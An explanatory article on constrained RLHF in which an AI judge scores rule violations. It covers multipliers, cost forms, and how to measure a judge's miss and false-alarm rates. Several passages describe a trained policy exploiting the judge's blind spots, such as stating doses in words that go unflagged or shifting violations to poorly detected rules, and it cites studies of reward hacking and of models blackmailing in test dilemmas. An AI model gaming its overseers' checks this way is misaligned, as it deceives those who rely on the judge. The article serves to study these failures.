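# How an AI judge's errors about rule violations carry through constrained training

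## How an AI judge comes to enforce written rules

A language model learns to write by predicting text, which doesn't keep it from producing replies that its developer would forbid. Developers therefore write rules about what the model must not do, collect its replies to many prompts, and train it further so that replies that break the rules become rare and useful replies become common. There are too many replies to check by hand. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), each training run produced 76,800 replies, even though the two models were fairly small. A second AI model, the judge, instead decides whether each reply breaks a rule. The judge makes mistakes, and training adjusts the model according to its verdicts whether they are right or wrong.

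### The training loop

Suppose a company is building a medical assistant. Its rule is that the assistant may explain medicines in general terms but must never state a dose for an individual patient. The company will tolerate violations in at most 2% of replies. The example and its numbers are hypothetical.

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over the possible replies to each prompt. For example, when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the policy produces several replies. One states a number of milligrams. Another explains that the dose depends on weight and age, and suggests checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist.

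Two models then score each reply. A reward model, which developers usually train on people's comparisons between replies, returns a number for helpfulness, called the reward. The judge receives the rule, the question and the reply, and returns a second number, called the cost, which here is 1 if it finds a breach and 0 if it doesn't. Developers can use a general-purpose language model as the judge by putting the rule in its prompt, train a dedicated cost model on labelled examples, or use a guard classifier, a model built to sort text into safe and unsafe. The cost can also take other values. For example, the judge that Lee and colleagues tested is given a fixed yes-or-no question about whether a reply helps to cause harm, and outputs the probability that the answer is yes.

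An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy slightly to make replies with high reward and low cost more probable, and the loop starts again with fresh replies from the changed policy. The replies the judge scores late in training therefore come from a model that its earlier verdicts have shaped.

### The limit and the multiplier

The company's task has a standard mathematical form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

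Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's reply, r is the reward and c is the cost. E is the expected value, the average over prompts and the policy's replies to them. The number b is the limit, which some papers call the budget or the threshold. When every cost is 0 or 1, the average cost is the flag rate, the share of replies that the judge marks as violations, and the company would set b to 0.02.

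Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this formulation to the training of language models on human feedback in *Safe RLHF*. They first wrote down a stricter goal, that every reply to every prompt be harmless. They replaced it with a limit on average harmfulness because reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible replies. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also limited the average in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, arguing that a limit on each reply would make the optimisation brittle. A policy can therefore meet the limit even if some of its replies are very harmful.

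Most methods solve the problem by folding the limit into the score. The policy maximises

r − λ(c − b)

where λ, the multiplier, is the weight on the cost. Training raises the multiplier while the measured average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average is below. Dai and colleagues use the rule

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost − b)

in which α sets the size of the step. Say that the assistant's multiplier stands at 1, that α is 10, and that the judge flags 5% of the latest replies. The excess over the limit is 0.03, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.3 and the multiplier becomes about 1.35.

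Suppose the reply with the dose earns a reward of 2.2 and the cautious reply earns 1.0. (The term λb is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) At the old multiplier, the dose reply, once flagged, scored 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, which was higher than the cautious reply's score. At the new multiplier it scores only 0.85, so training shifts probability towards the cautious reply. If the flag rate then falls to 1%, the next update lowers the multiplier to about 1.18, and the dose reply scores 1.02, slightly above the cautious reply again. The process hovers around the limit instead of driving violations to zero, and where breaches earn reward, it tends to use up the whole allowance.

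In real runs, the multiplier changes more gently. Dai and colleagues started it at 1 in their first round and set α to 0.01, so an excess of one unit of cost raised it by about 1% per update. They estimated the average cost from a moving average of recent scores. Pandit and colleagues instead use a fixed weight, which they apply only while the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy then exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. With rewards of up to 1 and an ε of 0.01, this guarantee requires a weight of at least 100. In their experiments, they chose a moderate weight without calculating it from R.

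Every part of this process uses the judge's numbers. The update does not include the violation rate v, the true share of replies that break the rule.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of error. The table lists both, with invented error rates for the medical assistant's judge.

| | Judge flags the reply (cost 1) | Judge passes the reply (cost 0) |
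|---|---|---|
| **Reply breaks the rule** | Correct flag: 80% of violations | Missed violation: 20% of violations (the miss rate, m) |
| **Reply keeps the rule** | False alarm: 1% of permitted replies (the false-alarm rate, f) | Correct pass: 99% of permitted replies |

A violation that the judge misses carries no penalty. If the policy states a dose in a form the judge does not recognise, that reply keeps its full reward of 2.2 however high the multiplier rises. A false alarm penalises a permitted reply, as when the judge mistakes the cautious reply about weight and age for a dose, and training then makes a useful answer rarer. The miss rate is a percentage of violations, while the false-alarm rate is a percentage of permitted replies, which are far more numerous.

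Both errors occur in real judges. Pandit and colleagues give an example of a false alarm from the cost model of Safe RLHF. A novelist asks how a character might pick a basic lock, and the reply says that this is not realistic without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this harmless reply as unsafe, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to keywords. Lee and colleagues found only the opposite error among their commercial judge's high-confidence verdicts. The judge confidently passed 30 of 267 replies that people had labelled harmful, a miss rate of about 11%, and raised no confident false alarms on permitted replies. A single figure for overall accuracy would not have shown that all the confident errors were misses.

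Research papers use the word "positive" in two opposite senses. In some, it means that the judge has found a violation, as in a medical test, so a missed violation is a false negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) follows this convention for a model that checks clinical recommendations, and its key metric is the false negative rate, or how often the checker approves a dangerous recommendation. In many other papers, especially those on verifiers (models that check whether an answer to a mathematical or programming problem is correct), "positive" means accepted, so a bad answer that slips through is a false positive. A "false positive rate of 1%" can therefore mean that a judge seldom punishes harmless replies or that it seldom lets bad ones through, and the reader has to find out which before using the number.

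### History

Optimisation under a cost limit is older than language models. Its standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions and allows only policies that keep the expected total of each cost within its limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the framework to neural networks that controlled simulated robots, using an algorithm designed to stay close to the limits at every step of learning. The designer of a simulation can write the cost as a function of the robot's state and action, but nobody can write such a function for "states a dose for an individual patient", so a judge has to supply the cost instead.

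Training on written principles began separately. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project at Anthropic, used about ten principles in plain English. In the first stage, a model criticised and revised its own replies using these principles, then learned from the revisions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of replies and chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these choices with human choices about helpfulness, trained one preference model on the mixture, and used its score as the reward. The method has rules and a judge, but no separate cost or limit. The single score combines harmlessness and helpfulness, and no one directly sets the trade-off between them.

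Safe RLHF separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and ranked pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues used these data to train a reward model and a cost model, which scores harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below zero. They then held the average cost under a limit, which they tightened from 0 in the first round of training to −3 in the second and third. This is a real constraint, but it applies to the cost model's own scale and does not translate directly into a percentage of harmful replies. The cost model also learned the rules indirectly, from the labels of people who were applying a written guide. Those people made mistakes too, and the research team accepted a batch of labels if it agreed with at least 90% of the sample it checked.

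In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI returned to written rules, but made them more specific by breaking each policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user". A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a reply, and the total reward was the ordinary helpfulness reward plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. On 518 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, mean accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. They had tuned the grader's instructions on the same replies, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy.

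Rule-based rewards adjust the score without setting a limit, so among these three methods for language models, only Safe RLHF imposes a constraint. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, and count rule-based rewards among the methods that combine two rewards heuristically. With a fixed penalty, developers choose how much a violation lowers the score and find out afterwards how many violations remain. If they set a limit on violations instead, training adjusts the multiplier to find the penalty needed to meet it.

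### Written rules in current training

The training recipes that the large laboratories have published since 2025 rely on model graders, and most combine several scores into one reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model scores each reply for compliance with a written content policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness, also from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. This formula penalises violations but doesn't rule them out, although the paper describes the goal as maximising helpfulness within the policy's constraints. A borderline reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, more than a fully compliant reply with a helpfulness of 0.4. A violation removes the reward entirely only if the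 safety score is 0.

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a reward that draws on both a model trained on human preferences and a "Critic", a prompted model that grades replies against rubrics fixed in advance. Smaller research projects sometimes base the reward directly on a ready-made guard classifier's output. In one baseline of *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, a completed task earns +1 if the classifier labels the agent's behaviour safe and −1 if it labels it unsafe, so a single wrong verdict reverses the sign of the reward.

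Anthropic has moved some way from lists of rules. Its new constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, keeps a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise explains reasons and leaves room for judgement. Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which such scoring went wrong. The researchers tried to stop a model from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 transcripts that a language-model judge had filtered for good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the scores of Anthropic's preference model did even worse, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in such dilemmas.

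Continuing work on true constraints is mainly theoretical. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two multiplier-based algorithms for conversations without a fixed length, with proofs that they converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets the stricter requirement that every version of the policy run during training must meet the limits, including versions that exist only to gather feedback. Chittepu and colleagues add a final test on prompts held back from training, and release the model only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is low enough. The cost model that judged responses during training also scores this test, so the bound accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's own errors.

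The medical company faces the same difficulty. At the end of its training run, the judge flags 1.9% of the assistant's replies, which appears to meet the 2% limit. But this judge misses one violation in five and wrongly flags one permitted reply in a hundred, so the true rate of violations may differ from the judged rate.

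## Choosing the form of the cost and the limit

Before the medical company measures its judge's errors, it has to decide what number the judge returns as a reply's cost and how the limit uses that number. Depending on these choices, an overlooked dose may add nothing to the reply's cost, add a little, or be offset by the low costs of other replies.

### Verdicts, probabilities and comparisons

The simplest cost is a yes-or-no verdict, scored 1 if the judge flags the reply and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is the flag rate, so a limit of 0.02 means the judge may flag at most 2% of replies. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *L3Ms* that any limit on the probability of a bad reply can take this form, because the probability of an event is the average of a 1-or-0 score for whether it happens.

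Violations that the judge scores below its cut-off don't count towards the limit. Suppose the assistant starts to write doses in words, such as "half of one adult tablet", and the judge gives each of these replies a 30% chance of breaking the rule. If the judge flags only replies above 50%, these replies all have a cost of 0, and the assistant could write doses this way every time without getting closer to the limit.

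If the company uses the probability itself as the cost, each of these replies costs 0.3. Say that all other replies are harmless and cost 0.005. The average then reaches the limit when about 5% of replies contain a dose in words, since 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02. Training now resists such replies, but it tolerates two and a half times as many as the company wanted. A probability works as a percentage only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the replies scored 0.3 really break the rule. Errors on harmless replies count too: a judge that gave 0.02 to every permitted reply would use up the whole limit before the first violation. (Experiments on how the two forms behave in training come later, with the methods for checking a judge.)

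The cost model of Safe RLHF learned from comparisons instead. Labellers chose the more harmful of two replies, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, relates their choices to the costs C:

P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The comparisons depend only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them all unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine which score separates safe replies from harmful ones. Dai and colleagues set that threshold at zero by also training on a safe-or-harmful label for each reply, with a penalty when a safe reply scores high or a harmful one scores low.

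These two demands can conflict. When labellers rank one harmless reply as slightly worse than another, the comparison pushes its score up while its label pushes the score down. Pandit and colleagues work through a small case in which the better reply has a score of −0.9. With K replies to a prompt there are K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but, in their calculation, only K labels. The score C of the worse reply settles where the two pressures balance:

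σ(C) = ((K − 1)/2) · (1 − σ(C + 0.9))

With five replies, (K − 1)/2 is 2 and C is about 0.1. The model ranks the two replies correctly but still scores a harmless one above the harm threshold.

This calculation doesn't quite fit the model being criticised. In the formula that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with a label for each of its two replies, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. The factor in front then becomes 1, and C settles at −0.45, on the safe side. The effect may still occur in practice, because a real network cannot choose each score independently, but the small case doesn't establish it.

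Pairwise training can also err in the opposite direction. If nine replies have a true cost of −1 and a tenth has a true cost of 12, the average is 0.3, which breaks a limit of 0. A model that scores the nine at −1 and the tenth at 4 puts every reply in the right order and on the right side of 0, but its average is −0.5, which appears to meet the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that this failure is typical because Bradley–Terry scores tend to spread symmetrically, while real costs include a few very severe cases.

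Li and colleagues trained policies on such scores in six simulated robot tasks, and five of the six ended above the true limit. On a navigation task with a limit of 20, the true cost was 27.0, against 20.7 for a policy trained on the true costs. A policy trained on a learned yes-or-no cost was too cautious on the same task. Its true cost was only 8.2, but it earned a reward of 5.8 instead of 23.5. Li and colleagues then required unsafe behaviour to score above a positive margin rather than just above zero, which brought the true cost to 18.5 with almost the full reward. They assumed that human feedback contains no errors. Their one small test on a language model compared win rates and model scores, so it doesn't show whether judges of text underestimate harm in the same way.

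### A classifier against a comparison model

For Certifiable Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues replaced the comparison-based cost with a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels and outputs a probability. In one test, they trained it on the Safe RLHF training data and ran both cost models on the same 1,000 replies, using the labels that came with the data.

| Cost model | False alarms (of 466 safe replies) | Missed violations (of 534 unsafe replies) |
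|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 422 (91%) | 0 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 22 (5%) | 8 (1.5%) |

On these figures, the older model flags nine in ten harmless replies, which makes it nearly useless as a cost. But 422 errors in 1,000 replies would mean an accuracy of 58%, and Dai and colleagues reported 85% to 96% for their cost models on their own test data. Differences in model version, cut-off or data probably explain part of the gap, so the older model's real false-alarm rate is uncertain.

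A second test used fresh replies and verdicts from the team's own experts. Of 1,000 replies by the Certifiable Safe RLHF policy, the new cost model passed 898, and the experts judged 56 of those harmful. The older model passed 230, of which 13 were harmful. About 6% of the replies each model passed were harmful, so the new model's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. But it also passed about four times as many harmful replies, which made up 5.6% of the policy's output. A limit that relies on this model would give those replies less weight or none.

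The experts' verdicts are not independent of the classifier, because the same small team wrote and labelled most of its data. The team's rule was that anything with a possible malicious use is unsafe whatever the user's intent, so the classifier and the experts may share blind spots. Dai and colleagues had also found evidence against the design. When they used a safety classifier's raw outputs as the cost, harm fell much less than with their own cost model, as judged by GPT-4. It is therefore unsettled which design trains safer policies. The company has a more practical reason to prefer labels, which is that its limit is a percentage and comparison scores are not.

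### One limit or several

Most developers have more than one rule. For example, the company might forbid the assistant to state individual doses, to diagnose, or to tell anyone to stop a prescribed medicine. Suppose the judge misses 20% of the doses and 5% of the diagnoses, but 80% of the advice to stop a medicine, because such advice is often only implied. The company could allow a flag rate of 2% for each rule, or limit the sum of the three rates to 6%. The policy in this table stays within the total limit (the table leaves out false alarms).

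| Rule | Miss rate | True violation rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual doses | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Diagnoses | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopping a medicine | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | | 22.5% | 6% |

One reply in five tells a patient to stop a medicine, but the total looks acceptable because the assistant no longer diagnoses. Training favours this exchange because, with a single multiplier λ, the average penalty is 0.95λ for a diagnosis and 0.2λ for advice to stop a medicine. If both earn similar rewards, training removes the diagnoses first.

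With separate limits, the third rule's flag rate of 4% would be too high, and the rule's multiplier would rise until the flag rate fell to 2%. The true rate would have fallen from 20% to 10%, which is still five times what the company intended. A weighted sum could do better by counting each flag for the third rule five times, but only if the company already knew that the judge catches one in five violations of that rule.

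Dhillon and colleagues set a separate minimum for each property they want in a model, because developers who combine the properties in a weighted sum have to find the weights by trial and error. Once the model meets a minimum, that requirement stops affecting training. This protects usefulness when the scores are right, but if a judge overlooks violations, the requirement stops affecting training too early. Safe RLHF instead used one cost for all 14 of its harm categories, so good detection in one category can hide poor detection in another.

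### Averages, prompts and thresholds

An average over all prompts lets low scores on some prompts offset harm on others. On the Safe RLHF scale, harmless replies score below zero, so they can cancel out harmful ones. If 90 replies score −2 and 10 score +15, the average is −0.3, which meets a limit of 0 even though one reply in ten is harmful. The policy could lower the average further just by making its harmless replies more cautious.

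A yes-or-no cost has no negative values, but violations can still be concentrated in a few prompts. If 2% of the company's prompts come from parents asking about a child's dose, the assistant could state a dose every time, and even a judge that made no errors would flag only 2% of all replies.

A limit on each prompt would prevent this, but it needs far more evidence. If training samples eight replies per prompt, the flag rate for one prompt can only be 0%, 12.5%, 25% and so on, so a 2% limit allows no flags. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of permitted replies will flag at least one of eight harmless replies about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸), which would put many harmless prompts over the limit. The judge's blind spots would also remain, because a prompt whose replies spell out doses in words would still seem to meet the limit.

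Developers can also penalise only the amount by which a cost exceeds a threshold. The effect depends on whether the threshold applies to the average or to each reply. In the example with 100 replies, the average of −0.3 is below a threshold of zero, so a penalty on the average would be zero. If the threshold applies to each reply, the 90 low scores count as 0 instead of −2, and the ten harmful replies bring the average excess across all 100 to 1.5. Pandit and colleagues apply the threshold to the average of each batch during training, so low scores can still offset high ones. They apply it to individual replies only when they choose the best of several finished answers. A threshold on each reply has the same weakness as a yes-or-no verdict, because a violation that the judge scores just below the threshold adds no penalty.

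### Adaptive and fixed penalties

The company must also decide how training sets the weight on the cost. An adaptive multiplier is supposed to find the right weight automatically. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) show in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that a right weight exists if some policy meets the limit with room to spare. That weight is at most the reward lost by switching from the best policy to that policy, divided by the spare room.

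Judge errors also affect the bound on the multiplier. Suppose an assistant that refuses every request earns 1 unit less reward than the best policy within the limit. If the judge never flags a refusal, the spare room is 0.02 and the multiplier is at most 50. If it wrongly flags 1% of refusals, the room shrinks to 0.01 and the bound doubles to 100. At 2%, there is no room left, and the refusing assistant can no longer be used to prove that a right weight exists.

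Even when a solution exists, training may not settle on it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that the policy and the multiplier can circle around the solution because each is updated in response to the other's last change. Standard guarantees cover only the average over all the versions of the policy produced during training, but the company releases the last one. Their algorithm predicts each update and then corrects it, and they prove that the last version converges. With a real neural network, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

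A fixed penalty avoids the circling. Pandit and colleagues prove that a weight of R/ε (the largest reward divided by the permitted excess) is enough, but their proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If rewards range from −R to R, the weight must be twice as large. The researchers trained with a weight of 20. For rewards between 0 and 1, that guarantees only that the excess is at most 0.05, which is large compared with a limit of 0.02. A weight of 30 put every reply on the safe side of their cost model's threshold, but it also lowered the helpfulness scores of many harmless replies.

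Experiments disagree about which solver works better. Dai and colleagues found that their adaptive multiplier did better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, but those weights applied even when the average cost was already low enough. Pandit and colleagues used a penalty that switches off below the limit. When they changed to this solver but kept the Safe RLHF cost model, the share of safe replies to 200 jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into harmful answers, rose from 57.0% to 67.5% by human verdict. Changing only the cost model helped about as much, raising the share to 71.0%, and changing both raised it to 91.5%. WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, gave similar figures, which makes bias in the team's verdicts a less likely explanation.

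Both solvers act on the judge's scores. If c is the true cost of a reply and ĉ is the judge's, then

E[c] = E[ĉ] + E[c − ĉ]

The trained policy's actual average level of violations equals the judge's average estimate plus the average amount by which the judge underestimates that level. A solver can hold the estimate near the limit, but no theorem about the Lagrange multiplier bounds the underestimate.

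### Deliberately conservative costs

Developers can try to make that second term negative by having the judge flag too much rather than too little. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*, for simulated robots that learn from recordings with few or no violations. They give a language model a description of the task and the safety rule, and instruct it to write a cost function stricter than the rule, so that situations close to a violation also count as unsafe. The function must flag every violation in a set of up to 100 known ones, and the share of safe data that it flags must fall within a preset range. If it fails either check, the language model receives the results and tries again.

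When Xue and colleagues added their system to an existing training method, the average cost over 17 tasks fell from 10.70 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 or less counts as safe. The average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, though some of the lost reward had presumably come from unsafe behaviour. The strict cost function doesn't account for the whole change, because the system also simulates future violations. But safety worsened when the researchers removed the instruction to be conservative.

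A comparable cost for the medical assistant might flag every reply that mentions a number of milligrams. It would catch many doses, but it would miss those written in words and would also penalize the statement that a standard tablet contains 500 mg, which the company's rule permits. Checking the function against known violations gives only limited protection against such misses. A function that flags all 100 known violations could, at 95% confidence, still miss up to about 3% of similar violations, and far more of any type absent from the sample.

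## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

So far the medical company has assumed that its judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted replies. To measure these two rates, it needs replies that people have labelled as violations or as permitted, without the judge's help. The 100 known violations in that example would come from these labelled replies.

### Labelling replies

The company should test the judge on replies from the policy it is about to train, because a judge that does well on another model's replies may do worse on these. It draws prompts from the training set, generates replies with the policy, and asks pharmacists to decide whether each reply states a dose for an individual patient. It then runs the judge on the same replies and calculates the miss rate from the replies the pharmacists labelled as violations and the false-alarm rate from the rest.

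The judge must use the same cut-off as in training. Lowering it from 50% to 25% would catch the doses written in words, which the judge scores at 30%, but it would also flag any permitted reply that scores between 25% and 50%.

Each rule and each kind of prompt needs its own pair of rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested a judge that decided whether titles recommended by other models existed in a catalogue. Measured against 201 human labels, the judge was wrong on 2% of films, 8% of local businesses and 22% of toys.

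The same study had two problems with its labels. In an early round, the annotator saw only the catalogue entries that the matching method under test had retrieved. The annotator therefore couldn't catch entries the method had missed, and it appeared to miss nothing on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels. The company would repeat this mistake if its pharmacists reviewed only flagged replies. In the final round, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have swayed the annotator. When 59 items were relabelled with the verdict hidden, 95% of the labels stayed the same, but the sample was too small to establish whether seeing the verdict had made a difference.

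Human labelling errors also distort the judge's measured miss rate more when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies break the rule. The pharmacists catch all of them but also mislabel 1% of the 9,900 permitted replies, which adds 99 false violations. The judge misses 20 of the real violations and correctly passes about 98 of the false ones. Its miss rate then appears to be 118 out of 199, or 59%, when the true rate is 20%. A second pharmacist should therefore review at least every reply that the first one labelled a violation.

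### Why accuracy misleads

If 1% of replies break the rule, a judge that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%. The company's judge catches 80% of violations and correctly passes 99% of the replies that follow the rule, but its accuracy is lower, at 98.8% (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.99).

Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of violations caught and the share of permitted replies passed, corrects the ranking. It is 50% for the judge that flags nothing and 89.5% for the company's judge. But a judge that missed 1% of violations and flagged 20% of permitted replies would also score 89.5%, even though it would be useless for enforcing a 2% limit.

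The F1 score, another common summary, combines the share of positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives found. In Ravikumar's test, declaring every title real earned an F1 of 0.78, against 0.90 for the best judge. Ravikumar instead chose between methods by net bias, the gap between the rate a method reports and the rate people find. The best judge's net bias was −4 percentage points, because its 16 wrongly rejected titles and 8 wrongly accepted ones partly cancelled out. A net bias that small is good enough for reporting a rate but not for training, where the policy can produce more of the violations that the judge misses and fewer of the harmless replies that it flags.

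### How many violations to label

Suppose the company wants to show that its judge misses fewer than 5% of violations. If the true miss rate were 5%, the judge would catch all n violations with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), so if the judge catches all 59 of 59 known violations, the company can claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the judge misses one, the company would need 93 known violations in total, with no other misses. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would need 299 with no misses.

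These numbers are counts of violations, so when 1% of replies break the rule, the company has to label about 5,900 random replies to find 59. The same sample contains more than 5,800 permitted replies, so measuring the false-alarm rate takes almost no extra work.

Estimating a higher miss rate takes even more violations. If the judge misses 20 out of 100 violations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If it misses 80 out of 400, the interval runs from about 16% to 24%.

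Stratified sampling reduces the labelling work by dividing the prompts into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 5% of the company's prompts ask about a dose for a particular person, and 18% of the policy's replies to them contain a dose. Those viol
ating replies account for 90% of all violations, and the company can find 59 of them by labelling about 330 replies to these prompts.

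The remaining 10% of violations are scattered over all the other prompts, perhaps in replies about side effects or travel. If the judge misses 15% of violations on dosing questions and 65% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20%. A sample of only dosing questions would put the miss rate at about 15%. But finding 59 of the scattered violations by random sampling would mean checking about 56,000 replies, so in practice the company has to search for them with keywords or a second model. It also has to keep a random sample to estimate what the search misses.

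Another way to test the judge is to write violations for it to find. But invented violations may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on models' unaltered replies.

### Judges that read a written policy

Published tests give an idea of the error rates to expect. The closest ones evaluate guard classifiers that take the developer's own rules as input. For example, DynaGuard receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript and answers PASS or FAIL, according to the prompt reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such guards.

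In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared several guards on two test sets. Their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, has 1,000 records, mostly of AI agents at work, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. The other, DynaBench, contains conversations. The error rates in this table follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Feng and colleagues report.

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety: miss rate | AdaptiveSafety: false-alarm rate | DynaBench: miss rate | DynaBench: false-alarm rate |
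|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 74% | 8% | 98% | 0% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 34% | 31% | 33% | 19% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 27% | 45% | 31% | 9% |

Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on a fixed list of harms, and it passes nearly every violation of a custom rule in DynaBench. Its precision there is still 100%, because everything it does flag is a violation. DynaGuard-8B catches about 70% of violations in both conversations and agent records, but its false-alarm rate is five times as high on the agent records. The 4-billion-parameter guard that Feng and colleagues trained reached 89% accuracy on their own test set but only 72% on DynaBench, below both versions of DynaGuard. A guard's results on its developers' own data may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle the company's rule.

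In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a guard without task-specific training missed 57 of 369 violations (15%) and wrongly flagged 85 of 238 permitted texts (36%). The study's own trained guard missed 6 violations and wrongly flagged one permitted text, again on data from the domain it was built for.

The company should compare candidate judges on the same replies. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests guards that check agents' proposed actions on one fixed set that people have reviewed, so that differences in recall reflect the guards and not the samples.

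### Candidate judges for training

The company may prefer a general-purpose model as its judge. At the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked several such models before choosing a weak and a strong judge for the training runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. Each prompt came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and each candidate judge decided which criteria the answer met. The researchers compared these decisions with the majority vote of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

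| Candidate judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all criteria, because each pair and the share of correct verdicts add up to 100%. The conditional rates are higher. For instance, if the reference panel rejected half of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 21% of that half.

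Every candidate judge gave too much credit more often than too little. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics is on things an answer should contain, so this result doesn't show whether the judges would also miss violations. A judge that too readily finds a required warning in a reply might also too readily find a forbidden dose, which would cause false alarms instead. The company therefore has to test its candidates on detecting rule violations, the task it will use them for.

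The reference is itself a panel of three models. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The members scored only 79 to 81 out of 100 against about 3,200 labels by human experts in each field, on different rubrics and answers. These scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. The measures aren't directly comparable, but agreement with other models probably makes a judge look more reliable than agreement with people would.

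Judges do much worse on disputed cases. Pan and colleagues collected 1,452 criteria on which four judges still disagreed after a second look. On these, the balanced accuracy of 12 judges ranged from 55.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 84.8% (OpenAI's o3), where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored 56%, down from 84% on an easier set. o3's score is probably too high, since o3 was one of the two models whose agreement determined the labels, and people agreed with a sample of the labels only 85% of the time. The ranking also doesn't capture errors that all four of the original judges shared, because Pan and colleagues discarded criteria on which the four agreed from the start.

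### Length, style and a judge's own outputs

Studies have found that judges comparing two answers can favour the answer in a certain position, longer answers and answers from their own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines each of these biases as an error within a recognisable group. To measure length bias, one takes all the comparisons in which the first answer is longer and the judge is, say, 70% to 80% confident in it, and checks how often people prefer that answer.

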